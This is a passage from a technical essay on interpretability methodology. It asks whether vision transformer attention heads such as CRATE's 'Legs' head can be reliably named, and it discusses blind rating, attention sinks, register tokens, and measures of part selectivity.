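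In the same experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared hand-picked units with random ones. Most of the hand-picked units came from other researchers' published collection of especially interpretable units, which critics suspected were not typical. The experiment found no significant difference in how well people predicted the two groups, which is some evidence against worrying too much about selection. But only ten people took part, and scores were already above 90 percent, which left little room for the hand-picked units to do better.

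The task was also as easy as the researchers could make it, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people on both this task and a slightly harder one. They drew 84 units at random from each of nine models, including two vision transformers, and had 30 people judge each unit. On extreme images, people answered correctly about 80 percent of the time.

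For two of the convolutional models, the new images then came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. How well people understood a unit on the extreme images did not reliably predict how well they understood it on the less extreme ones.

In the vision transformers, Zimmermann and colleagues tested MLP units but no attention heads, so the percentages don't carry over to heads named "Legs" or "Beak", though the pattern probably does. Vaze and colleagues picked heads with focused maps, and a name based on a head's clearest maps may do little to help predict where the head attends in an ordinary image.

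Pictures that look informative can also fail to help. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two patches in an image would change a unit's activation more if covered. Some had seen synthetic images optimised to excite the unit. These images gave people no better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did.

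Unlike the naming of heads, all of these experiments allow a participant to be wrong. When Yu and colleagues judged CRATE's maps, they knew which head each map came from and what they hoped to see, and they report no second opinion. A person who already believes that head 0 is "Legs" will tend to count a map that covers the legs and half the belly as a match. Yu and colleagues mention no image on which one of the four heads missed its part, so a reader can't tell whether there were any.

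### Inspection as a source of hypotheses

A natural objection is that this asks too much of visual inspection, since its purpose is to find ideas, and ideas aren't expected to come with significance tests. Someone has to notice that head 0 seems to follow legs before anyone can measure it, and requiring proof at that stage would mostly prevent people from noticing things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for much stricter statistics in the field, but its framework is not meant for exploratory work intended to generate hypotheses.

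For CRATE, the reply defends the choice of the four heads but not how Yu and colleagues use them. They treat the figure as confirming an idea about how transformers should divide objects into parts, so the names are no longer just suggestions.

A better procedure wouldn't take long. The 12 heads of one layer and 30 animal photographs drawn at random give 360 maps, which one person can judge in an hour at ten seconds each. The rater sees each map laid over its photograph, in random order and without the head's number, and chooses one of the six part names or "no part". A rater who tends to choose "legs" too often will then do so for every head alike. By comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1) would cost about 25,000 dollars.

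The paper should also show all 12 heads, not just the good ones. Yu and colleagues showed every head elsewhere in their appendix, where they added noise to an image and printed the maps of all six heads in one layer of the Small model. There they wrote about edges and textures, describing one head as attending first to the texture of a door and then, as the noise increased, to edges. This was a single image and a different version of CRATE, so it doesn't contradict the four names, but it gives a more mixed picture of what heads attend to.

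A second rater would show whether the names mean the same thing to different people. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two people who often say "legs" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters decide for 50 maps whether the bright area is on the legs. Both say yes to 30 and no to 10, and they disagree on the other 10. They agree on 80 percent. But each says yes 70 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is only moderate. A low value for "Ear" and a high one for "Legs" would tell us which of the names needs a better definition. High agreement wouldn't prove a name right, since two people can make the same mistake.

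To allow for the search through 72 pairs, we can shuffle the ratings. We first find the highest share of images in which any one head received any one part name. Then we randomly reassign the 12 ratings among the heads within each image and find the highest share again. We do this 20 times, which shows how high the share gets when the ratings don't depend on the head. If the real share is higher than all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 draws are enough to get below 0.05 in a test of this kind. Every shuffle repeats the whole search, so we don't have to assume that the pairs are independent. The shuffle tests only whether a head is consistent, so a head that always attended to the bottom of the picture would still pass as "Legs".

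The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had not corrected for the number of places they tested. In a similar example from the paper, a language model with random weights was given 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the many measurements of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance level. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes this kind of error, but not effects that are large compared with chance and still no larger than those in an untrained network.

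The maps shown to blind raters should include some from a copy of CRATE with random weights. An untrained head can still respond to colour or brightness, so dark legs against pale grass may be enough to produce a convincing map. If the raters say "legs" as often for the best untrained head as for head 0, training did not make head 0 look like a legs head.

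## What does an attention map leave out?

Blind raters and an untrained copy of CRATE can show whether a pattern in the maps is real and whether training produced it. But the raters see only heatmaps, which omit much of what a head computes. Some omissions make a head look more selective for legs than it is. Others leave the heatmap accurate about where the head attends but make it weaker evidence of what the head adds to [CLS].

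### Attention has to go somewhere

As the "Wheelhouse" head showed, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when its part is absent. The softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Patches with scores of 4, 2 and 0 get weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and so do patches with scores of −4, −6 and −8. The brightest patch may therefore match the head's query very well, or only less badly than the other patches do. The map looks the same in both cases, so at most it shows that legs scored higher than the rest of the image.

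In trained transformers, surplus attention weight often collects on a few tokens, called attention sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a token as an ε-sink for a set of queries if each query places at least 1 − ε of its weight on that token, or at least 90 percent when ε = 0.1. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains sinks in language models as a consequence of the softmax. When a head needs little or no input, the redundant weight goes to the first token of the text, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. *EDIT* (2025) finds that [CLS] receives a disproportionate share of attention in vision transformers.

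### The share that [CLS] keeps

CRATE's maps leave out the weight on [CLS], so heads that put very different amounts of weight on the legs can produce the same map. Suppose the "Legs" head puts 0.90 of its weight on [CLS], 0.06 on the legs and 0.04 on the rest of the image. The map shows the legs with 0.06 / 0.10, or 60 percent, of the remaining weight. If the head instead put 0.10 on [CLS], 0.54 on the legs and 0.36 elsewhere, the map would still show 60 percent, although the legs would receive nine times as much weight.

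Książek and colleagues apply the softmax to the whole sequence and then drop the entry for [CLS]. They consider this order necessary for reconstructing the flow of information properly. In the first example, their method would give the legs 0.06. CRATE's own layers also include [CLS] in the softmax, so the printed maps differ from the weights the model uses.

CRATE's design gives some reason to expect that [CLS] gives itself a large share of its attention. A CRATE head uses the same projection for queries and keys, so the score of [CLS] with itself is the squared length of its shadow in the head's subspace. A patch can score higher only if its shadow is longer than [CLS]'s. In the earlier example with three patches, the shadow of [CLS] was (2, 0), so its score was 4 with itself and 3 with the leg. Including [CLS] in the softmax lowers the leg's weight from 0.844 to 0.256 and gives [CLS] 0.696.

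With 784 patches instead of three, the patches together could still outweigh [CLS], so researchers would have to measure [CLS]'s share of the attention. They could print this number, one per image, under each map.

Leaving out [CLS] doesn't change how the patches compare with one another, so a head that attends more to legs than to other parts of the image does so however much weight [CLS] keeps. The omission matters more when judging whether the head's output carries information about legs, because a head that takes 6 percent of its input from the legs may add very little about them.

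### Contrast, masks and smooth edges

Plotting software typically rescales each map so that the lowest weight is darkest and the highest is brightest. On CRATE's grid, an even spread would give every patch a weight of about 0.0013. A map with weights from 0.0012 to 0.0014 and a map with weights from 0.0001 to 0.05 would both fill the full range of colours, though the brightest patch gets only 17 percent more weight than the darkest in the first map and 500 times as much in the second.

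Turning an attention map into a mask also hides whether the attention was concentrated or nearly flat. Keeping the highest weights until they add up to 60 percent of the total always produces a mask, but if the map is nearly flat, the mask's edges depend on differences in the fourth decimal place.

Enlarging the grid of attention weights to image size adds detail that the model never computed. Each weight in a CRATE map covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels, so a horse's leg 12 pixels wide spans two or three patches at most. Smooth interpolation turns those patches into a soft shape that may seem to follow the leg's outline. A colour scale and an uninterpolated copy of the map would let readers judge how strong and precise the head's selectivity is.

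### A weight is not a contribution

Even with the true weights on display, brightness doesn't show how much a patch adds to the head output. Patch j contributes

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\, W_O v_j$$

to token i, so its contribution depends on the value vector as well as the weight. Suppose the output matrix leaves lengths unchanged. A patch with weight 0.5 and a value vector of length 1 contributes a vector of length 0.5. A patch with weight 0.2 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 1. The map makes the first patch two and a half times as bright, although it contributes half as much.

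Norm-weighted attention plots the length of each patch's contribution to the head's output instead of its attention weight. This makes the map a better guide to what the output carries, but two long contributions in opposite directions still cancel each other, and both patches would look bright. The length also doesn't show whether a contribution concerns legs, fur or the kind of animal.

In at least one model, large attention weights and small values seem to occur together. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Isolated background patches stood out as bright spots in maps computed from the model's keys and queries, but not in maps computed from its values. They suggest that the unusual part of these patches' tokens lies in directions that the value matrix sends to zero. They based this on looking at the maps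 and left the explanation to later work.

A CRATE map should be a better guide to contributions than the map of a standard transformer, because the shadow that determines a patch's score is also its value. A patch therefore can't get a large positive score while its value is close to zero. But the printed code has a separate output matrix, which could still shrink what a bright patch adds. The largest contribution may also come from [CLS], which isn't on the map. In the three-patch example, [CLS] contributes a vector of length 1.39 to the weighted sum, and the leg contributes one of length 0.38.

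### A patch token holds more than its patch

A bright cell in an attention map marks the image patch where a token started. By the penultimate layer, that token has received information from other tokens many times, so the information the head copies from it may be about a different part of the image.

Darcet and colleagues randomly picked one ordinary patch token per image from the output of the largest DINOv2 model and trained a linear classifier to predict the image's ImageNet class from that token alone. The classifier was right 65.8 percent of the time, compared with 86.0 percent for [CLS]. A 14-by-14-pixel patch of fur or grass could hardly identify one of 1,000 classes that often, so a lot of the information must have come from other parts of the image.

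The mixing is far from complete, since a linear model could predict a patch's exact position from its ordinary token 41.7 percent of the time. On a dataset of aircraft types, classification from one ordinary token was 17.1 percent accurate, compared with 87.3 percent from [CLS]. Ordinary tokens seem to hold the broad subject of the picture along with local content, but little of the detail that separates one aircraft from another.

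In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the ImageNet test on more models. One ordinary token gave 50.0 percent accuracy in the largest DINOv2 model and 55.6 percent in the smallest. It gave 69.2 percent in a medium-sized DeiT3, which, like CRATE, learned from class labels. These figures are for final tokens, and the tokens that enter the penultimate layer have probably mixed somewhat less.

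The "Legs" head may attend to leg patches but copy the information "horse" from them, and a head that attends to the flank may be picking up information about legs. Both possibilities are compatible with part selectivity, but they weaken the inference that a head outputs information about legs because the leg is bright in its attention map.

Attention rollout is an attempt to trace attention back to the original patches. For each layer, it averages the attention tables of all heads into one table A, then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent what each token keeps of itself. It then multiplies the results across L layers:

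$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_l + I), \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \cdots \tilde{A}_2 \tilde{A}_1$$

Suppose that in layer 1, the flank token puts 0.6 of its attention on the leg and 0.4 on itself, while the leg token attends only to itself. After averaging these weights with the identity matrix, the flank token counts as 0.3 leg and 0.7 flank. If the ordinary map of a head in layer 2 gives the flank 0.8 and the leg 0.2, tracing back through layer 1 raises the leg's share to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44.

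This example traces a single head, but full rollout averages the heads in every layer, which hides the named head's own pattern. To use rollout to label a head, a researcher would have to roll out the layers below it and then apply only that head's weights. Rollout also treats weights as contributions and ignores the MLPs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, describes a variant that uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a class's score is to small changes. The resulting map is specific to a class, such as "horse", but not to a head.

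### Bright spots in empty background

In many vision transformers, some of the brightest spots in an attention map fall on plain background, such as sky or a wall. Darcet and colleagues traced these artefacts to a small group of unusual tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, most output tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37 percent were above 150. The unusual tokens were roughly ten times as long as the others, and they appeared mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training.

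These tokens hold little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image. A linear model predicted their position correctly only 22.8 percent of the time. But using just one of them to identify the aircraft type gave 79.1 percent accuracy, compared with 17.1 percent for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues infer that the model reuses the tokens of redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

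The spots make the rest of a map hard to see, even where it is accurate. Suppose 20 leg patches have a weight of 0.01 each and one patch of sky has 0.3. On a scale from 0 to the highest weight, each leg patch has about 3 percent of full brightness, so a researcher would probably overlook the head even though it gives legs a fifth of its weight. The unusual tokens are also more common near the borders of an image. Hooves are often close to the bottom border, so an artefact there could look like attention to a foot.

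The CRATE model with the "Legs" head may have artefacts even though it is fairly small. Darcet and colleagues found unusual tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of DeiT3 and OpenCLIP. The original DINO had none. None of these experiments included CRATE. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found that some patches in the Large version of DINOv2 dominated the attention map although their tokens had ordinary lengths, so filtering out long tokens wouldn't reliably clean the map.

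### What registers change

Darcet and colleagues removed the artefacts by training models with registers, which are extra learned tokens that the model processes alongside the patches and discards at the output. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, though they used four in most experiments.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, achieved much the same effect without retraining. They found that in OpenCLIP the long tokens first appear after the MLP in layer 6, and that fewer than ten of that layer's neurons consistently activate strongly at those tokens. They then added an empty token to the input, copied the highest activation of each of these neurons to it, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long vector and the attention it draws moved to the added token, outside the image.

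The table gives their results. Map overlap is the overlap between outlined objects and a mask made from the last layer's attention map, averaged over heads. Object discovery is the share of PASCAL VOC 2007 images in which a separate algorithm correctly located an object using the model's internal features.

| Model | Registers | Map overlap | Object discovery | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
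| DINOv2, Large | None | 38.3 | 32.2 | 86.3 |
| DINOv2, Large | Trained | 33.9 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| DINOv2, Large | Added without training | 38.9 | 53.8 | 86.3 |
| OpenCLIP | None | 34.7 | 30.8 | 77.4 |
| OpenCLIP | Added without training | 40.0 | 30.9 | 77.5 |

The object discovery algorithm works from keys, queries or values, so DINOv2's large improvement there isn't evidence about its attention maps. In the column that measures the maps, the added register raised OpenCLIP's overlap by 5.3 points but hardly changed DINOv2's. DINOv2 with trained registers has clean-looking maps and the lowest overlap in the table, although it classified more individual pixels correctly (91.4 percent, compared with 87.6 without registers). It comes from a separate training run, so registers may not be the only cause of these differences. Because all these maps are averages over heads, the scores don't show whether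 a register would make a single head's map easier to name.

Jiang and colleagues could also place the bright spots wherever they liked, even in the shape of a heart, so the spots don't depend on what a patch shows. They do affect performance, though. When the researchers switched the neurons off without moving the activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20 percent. In another experiment, they moved the spots onto misleading words written across photographs. This reduced how often the words led CLIP to the wrong answer from 50.5 to 7.5 percent of cases, which suggests that the model loses the content of a patch when its token becomes one of the long ones.

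The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) points out that registers relocate the sink. This brings back the problem with CRATE's formula. If a head puts 0.7 of its weight on registers and the software rescales the remaining 0.3 to fill the map, the map looks clean and the legs look important. A map from a model with registers should come with the share of attention that the registers receive.

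### Can attention explain a model's answer?

Researchers who study language already disagreed about whether attention weights explain what a model does. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the main experiments in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and found that the predictions could stay the same. Serrano and Smith found only a weak correlation between attention and gradient-based measures of importance. Removing words with high attention often made little difference to the result, and removing words with low attention sometimes ruined it.

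Attention weights hardly matter when the tokens have similar values, and mixing makes an image's tokens more alike, so it isn't surprising that different weights can give the same answer. But the fact that other weights would have given the same answer doesn't show that the weights the model used had no effect on it.

In Kadem and Zheng's account, Wiegreffe and Pinter settled much of the dispute by separating plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model relies on, so that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model. An explanation can have either property without the other. A map that shows a "Legs" head attending to a horse's legs is highly plausible. It is faithful as an account of how the model recognises horses only if the head has the functional role its name suggests, which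 no map can establish.

Newer work on images supports this. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, OpenCLIP's maps changed visibly but its accuracy hardly changed. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar result for models that answer questions about pictures. Some image tokens in these models act as attention sinks. When the researchers removed one, its attention moved to another sink in the text rather than to the relevant object, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

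Attention maps have some value as explanations. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other ways of highlighting the regions behind a diagnosis. Attention maps generally did better than GradCAM, a standard gradient-based method, but worse than methods designed for transformers, and their performance varied with context. *HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 explanation methods on 10 architectures and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers.

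The same benchmark also casts doubt on Faithfulness Correlation, a score meant to measure how well a map predicts the effect of removing parts of the input. The score was indistinguishable from noise in every combination of model and method for which *HiLRP* could compute it. A researcher who wanted to defend the name "Legs" by citing a high Faithfulness Correlation for the head's map would first have to show that a random map scores lower.

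## Does the head follow the part, or something that goes with the part?

A correct map of where the "Legs" head attends doesn't show why it attends there. In an ordinary photograph of a horse, the legs are low in the picture, thin, upright and touching the ground, and they often contrast with the background. A head that responded to any one of these features could produce maps like the ones Yu and colleagues labelled "Legs".

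Some of these alternatives would make the name more wrong than others. If the head attends to the bottom of every picture, the name is wrong. If it follows thin vertical edges, its map does depend on the image, but it will also highlight fence posts and tree trunks. If it follows the legs of animals but ignores those of chairs and people, the name is right but too broad.

### Simpler features that could explain the map

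Some heads seem to sort patches by very simple features. In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a tool that plots a head's queries and keys together, so that a query generally lies close to the keys it attends to. They gave a standard vision transformer synthetic images in which only colour or brightness changed, in all orientations. Among the plots for all 144 heads, they found one head that arranged grey patches by brightness and another that arranged coloured patches by hue, regardless of their position in the image. On synthetic images of wave patterns, which look like blurred stripes, one head separated patches by the spacing and angle of the stripes.

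A head sensitive to the angle of stripes could pick out legs, since a leg against grass is an upright band with an edge on each side. But in a picture made only of stripes, a head has little else to distinguish patches by, and it might respond to something different in photographs. Yeh and colleagues also looked at attention between patches, not from [CLS], and they found these heads by browsing. Their results make it plausible that a head could follow vertical edges, but they don't show that CRATE's head 0 does.

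A head could detect even something as complicated as contact with the ground, because a transformer can build such a feature in steps. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared models trained in six ways and found that all of them had heads in which each patch attends to a neighbour in a fixed direction, such as the patch above it. They argue that a model needs these heads to check whether two features occur side by side in a particular arrangement. Li and colleagues found similar heads in two early layers of their model, including one in which each patch attends to the patch beneath it. The token of a hoof patch could therefore record early on that there is grass below, and a later head could attend to anything that stands on grass.

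Colour can be just as hard to separate from a part. When Li and colleagues examined a last-layer head on a photograph of a macaw, [CLS] attended to four groups of patches that matched the bird's blue wings. From that picture alone, "blue" is as good a name for the head as "wings". To choose between them, we would need a bird with wings of another colour, or a blue object without wings.

Any head that follows legs also follows things that go with legs, because it has to find them by features such as shape, position and surroundings. So evidence that head 0 uses vertical edges wouldn't refute its name. A better test is how the head behaves on images where legs and vertical edges don't occur together. If it still picks out the legs of a horse lying on its side and ignores a fence, "legs" is a better description than "vertical edges". An engineer whose model only ever sees standing horses might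 not care about the difference, but it matters to the argument of Yu and colleagues, who use the head as evidence that CRATE divides objects into parts.

### How to measure part selectivity

To measure whether a head favours legs, we need images in which annotators have outlined the legs. PartImageNet has part outlines for many kinds of animals and vehicles, PASCAL-Part covers animals and people, and PACO covers everyday objects such as chairs and tables. A researcher could use all three to find out which kinds of legs the name "Legs" fits.

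The outlines have to be transferred to the patch grid. Let m_j be the fraction of patch j that the part covers, and let the attention weights a_j add up to 1 over the N patches. The score that Pande and colleagues used for words then becomes the part's enrichment, its share of the attention over its share of the area:

$$E = \frac{\sum_j a_j m_j}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j m_j}$$

Fractions matter for thin parts. If a patch counted as "leg" only when the leg filled most of it, a leg 12 pixels wide that straddled two 16-pixel columns would not be counted at all.

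Suppose legs cover 20 of 196 patches and receive 0.30 of the attention. Their share of the area is 0.102, so the enrichment is 2.9. To allow for the legs' position in the picture as well, we average the head's maps over many other images and lay the average map over this image's legs. If \(\bar{a}_j\) is the average weight on patch j, the gain over position is

$$G = \frac{\sum_j a_j m_j}{\sum_j \bar{a}_j m_j}$$

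Suppose the average map, computed without this image, gives the legs 0.25. The gain is then 0.30 / 0.25, or only 1.2. Most of the enrichment comes from the head's general tendency to attend to the place where the legs happened to be.

We should also compare the legs with the rest of the animal, because a head that attends to whole animals will give more attention to legs than to grass. Suppose the animal covers 80 patches and receives 0.75 of the attention. The legs cover a quarter of those patches, so a head that spread this attention evenly over the animal would give them about 0.19.

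| Baseline | Expected share for the legs | Actual share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over the image | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| The head's average map | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| Even spread over the animal | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

The average attention maps of real heads are far from flat. Walmer and colleagues averaged each head's attention map from [CLS] over 5,000 ImageNet images. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, another model trained without labels, the averages tended to be blobs in the middle of the picture. The researchers attribute this to photographers placing the subject in the centre. A part usually near the centre will therefore get more attention than its area predicts, even from a head that doesn't distinguish one part from another.

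The averages looked different in CLIP and in a model trained with class labels. The later layers of those models showed scattered bright patches that recurred across heads and layers and seemed to have no spatial meaning, possibly because of artefact tokens. CRATE was also trained with class labels, but its average maps could look like either kind, so a position baseline for "Legs" would have to come from head 0's own average map.

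But a gain near 1 doesn't prove that a head follows position. If every horse stood in the same place, a head that tracked legs perfectly would produce the same map for every image. That map would equal its average map, so the gain would be 1. The gain can distinguish following legs from following position only if the legs appear in different places across images. In a picture of a horse rolling on its back, the average map might give the legs only 0.05. A head that still gave them 0.30 would have a gain of 6, while a head that always attended to the bottom of the picture would have a gain of about 1.

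There is some reason to doubt that a head in CRATE's penultimate layer attends to a fixed position. Li and colleagues compared attention patterns in a standard 12-layer model over 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. Many heads in the lower layers had nearly the same pattern for every image, while patterns in the higher layers varied with the content. They found consistent results in three other models.

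But a map can change from image to image without following any one part. In the same model, Li and colleagues found that head 9 of the last layer attended to a fence in the background of one photograph and to a face in another. Someone who had seen only the second photograph might have named the head "Face". A head can also respond to both position and content. It may generally prefer patches low in the image, but more or less strongly depending on what the image shows. The invented head with a gain of 1.2 could be a head of this kind.

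### Pulling legs apart from what goes with them

We can use altered images to separate explanations that ordinary photographs can't. If we move or replace the legs, the bright area should appear in a different place under each explanation.

| If the head follows | Photograph turned upside down | Photograph turned on its side | Animal pasted into the sky | Fence posts, no animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
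| Legs | Legs, now at the top | Legs, now horizontal | Legs | No preference for the posts |
| Low position | Bottom of the picture | Bottom of the picture | Bottom of the picture | Bottom of the picture |
| Thin vertical edges | Legs, now at the top | Other edges that are now vertical | Legs | Posts |
| Contact with the ground | Feet, unless the ground has to be below them | Feet, unless the ground has to be below them | Not the feet | Foot of each post |
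| Contrast with the background | Legs, if they stand out | Legs, if they stand out | Whatever stands out against the sky | Posts, if they stand out |

Testing whether a head follows legs takes more than one alteration of the picture. Turning the picture upside down moves the legs away from the bottom but leaves their edges vertical. A quarter turn makes those edges horizontal. Mirroring the picture from left to right leaves the legs low and upright, so it can't rule out either position or edge direction, though it would reveal a head that merely attends to the left side.

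To test for contrast, we can keep the animal the same and change the background. Dark legs that stand out against snow are hard to see against dark soil. If replacing the snow with soil lowers the legs' share of attention from 0.30 to 0.12, and the outline of the legs hasn't changed, contrast accounts for much of the original 0.30.

A line drawing removes fur, colour and shading but keeps the shape of the animal. A head that still attends to the legs in a drawing can't depend on brown fur. It could still depend on vertical edges, which the drawing keeps, so we would also need drawings of animals lying down, whose legs usually aren't vertical.

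Yeh and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student in vision science about their tool, and the student suggested a more precise test. The same patch of vertical stripes would appear in two images, as part of a zebra in one and an umbrella in the other, to see whether attention changes with the context. For "Legs", we could use the same upright brown strip as a horse's leg and as a fence post. The strip's pixels are identical in both pictures, so any difference in the attention it receives must come from its surroundings. If the strip gets a high weight in both, the head is following the strip's appearance.

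If a bush hides a horse's legs and the attention head still attends to the same patches, it could be following low position or contact with the ground. It could also be attending to where the legs should be, because by the penultimate layer the bush's tokens may contain information about the horse above it. We can distinguish these possibilities by covering the legs of an upside-down horse. The head's attention will stay at the bottom of the picture if it follows low position, but will move to the top if it locates the hidden legs from the rest of the horse.

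For images without legs, the share of attention isn't a suitable measure, because a map of the patches always adds up to 1. A better one compares each patch with [CLS]. If s_j is the head's score for patch j before the softmax, then

$$\log \frac{a_j}{a_{\text{CLS}}} = s_j - s_{\text{CLS}}$$

when the weights come from a softmax that includes [CLS]. In pictures of fish or empty fields, the highest value of this difference should be clearly lower than in pictures with legs. If it isn't, the head responds as strongly to something else.

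Altered images introduce new problems. Pasting a horse into the sky creates a sharp border, and the head may respond to that border. To check, we can paste in a piece of the horse's flank the same way and see whether it attracts as much attention. The model may also fail to recognise an upside-down horse, in which case a change in the attention map could reflect that general failure rather than how the head responds to legs. Researchers should therefore report results separately for images the model still classifies correctly, and use natural photographs of unusual poses where they can find them.

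With enough variety in the images, we can estimate the effect of each feature at once. The logarithm of a softmax weight is the patch's score minus a constant that is the same for the whole image, so a simple model is

$$\log a_j = c + \beta_1\,\text{leg}_j + \beta_2\,\text{low}_j + \beta_3\,\text{edge}_j + \beta_4\,\text{contrast}_j + \text{error}$$

with a separate constant c for each image. If β₁ is 0.7, a leg patch gets about e^0.7, or twice, the weight of another patch with the same height, edges and contrast. In ordinary photographs of standing animals, nearly every leg patch is also low and has vertical edges, so the model couldn't reliably divide the credit between them. It would need pictures of fences, tables and lying animals to do so.

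The same photographs can show how broad the name should be. If head 0 attends to table legs as strongly as to horse legs, "thin supports" might describe it better than "legs". If it attends to horse legs but not to those of tables or people, the label should be "animal legs".

### Scores for objects, not parts

Walmer and colleagues came close to measuring part selectivity by comparing attention maps with outlines from PartImageNet. They sampled 5,294 images, up to 500 from each of 11 broad groups such as bipeds, quadrupeds and cars. They made masks from the maps as Caron and colleagues had done, then calculated how much the masks overlapped with the outlines.

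But they were testing whether attention heads separate the main object from its background, and they don't report separate scores for legs, heads or tails. They got almost the same results on COCO with object outlines. The paper doesn't explain how they combined the part outlines, but they presumably merged them into whole objects, so a "Legs" head would score badly here too.

They also report only the best head in each layer, and don't say whether they chose it once for all images or separately for each image. If they chose it separately for each image, the result is a best-head score like the one for CRATE.

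The overlap with objects stopped rising at around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. In CLIP and the model trained with class labels, it then fell in the middle of the network. CRATE also learned from class labels, and its named heads are in the penultimate layer. This is some reason to measure what those heads follow rather than assume that late heads follow objects or their parts.

Walmer and colleagues did study parts in the patch tokens. They averaged the tokens that fell on each outlined part, sorted the averages into clusters, and checked how often the parts in a cluster were of the same kind. The clusters matched the parts best in the model trained with class labels, with DINO and MoCo close behind, and the match was generally best around layers 9 to 11 of 12. So tokens at about the depth of CRATE's named heads can contain information that distinguishes parts. A "Legs" head needs such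 information to find legs in different animals, but the clusters don't show whether any head uses it.

A more recent measure covers every head rather than only the best one. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers for use with language models. In one version, every patch could attend to every other patch, while in another, most layers limited attention to small windows. When they looked at the maps, some heads seemed to attend more to objects and others more to the background, particularly in the first version.

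To measure this, they add up the attention that each patch receives from all the others. They then calculate the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen foreground patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that the head doesn't separate them. The head's score on an image is

$$\text{SHS} = \max(\text{AUROC},\ 1 - \text{AUROC})$$

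so a head that strongly favours the background scores as well as one that strongly favours the object. The Semantic Head Specialization index is the average over images, layers and heads. It was 0.606 for the model with full attention and 0.577 for the one with windows. Among 16 publicly available models, the 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631 and the five that mostly used windows averaged 0.585, with no overlap between the groups.

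One clear advantage of AUROC over a part's share of attention is that a single very bright patch can't produce a high AUROC. Suppose one of 20 leg patches gets 0.281 of the weight and the other 19 get 0.001 each. The legs' total is 0.30, so the enrichment is still 2.9. If the remaining 0.70 is spread evenly over the other 176 patches, each gets about 0.004, more than 19 of the 20 leg patches get, so the AUROC for legs is only 0.05.

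The published formula takes the maximum separately for each image, so it doesn't penalise a head for changing direction, a weakness that would matter for naming heads. A head with an AUROC of 0.7 on half the images and 0.3 on the other half has an average AUROC of 0.5, but its index is 0.7. Taking the maximum also raises the score a head would get by chance. If the weights on 196 patches were independent random numbers and an object covered 80 of them, the expected score would be about 0.53. Neighbouring patches tend to have similar weights, which would raise the chance score further.

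He and colleagues say that heads keep their preference across images. They support this with more maps and by classifying each head by what it favours in the majority of images. In the middle layers of the full-attention model, 78.1 percent of heads favoured objects by this rule. But the rule would count a head as an object head whether it favoured objects in 51 percent of images or in all of them.

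The index has no position baseline either, so a head that always attended to the centre would score well on photographs with the subject in the middle. One of the paper's checks suggests that contrast could also raise the score. For charts and documents, He and colleagues used a brightness threshold to define the foreground, so lines, bars and text counted as foreground and light areas as background. The full-attention model scored 0.627 on these images, slightly higher than its 0.606 on COCO. Heads that separate dark areas from light ones would produce this result without recognising any objects.

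The index was also highest early in training. For the full-attention model, it fell from 0.627 after 2,000 training steps to 0.606 after 8,000, while the average score on 20 image tasks rose from 21.5 to 40.9. He and colleagues don't claim that the index tracks progress within a training run. But if a barely trained model separates foreground from background this well, simple features may account for much of the separation. A score from an untrained model would be a useful comparison.

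None of these four papers scores a fixed head on a named part. To do that for "Legs", a researcher could keep AUROC but compare leg patches with the rest of the animal, use attention from [CLS], and average over images without taking the maximum. Scoring the head's average map against the same outlines would give the position baseline. If head 0 had an AUROC of 0.80 and its average map had 0.77, position would explain nearly all of the head's apparent preference for legs.

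## Does naming a head by its output give a firmer label?

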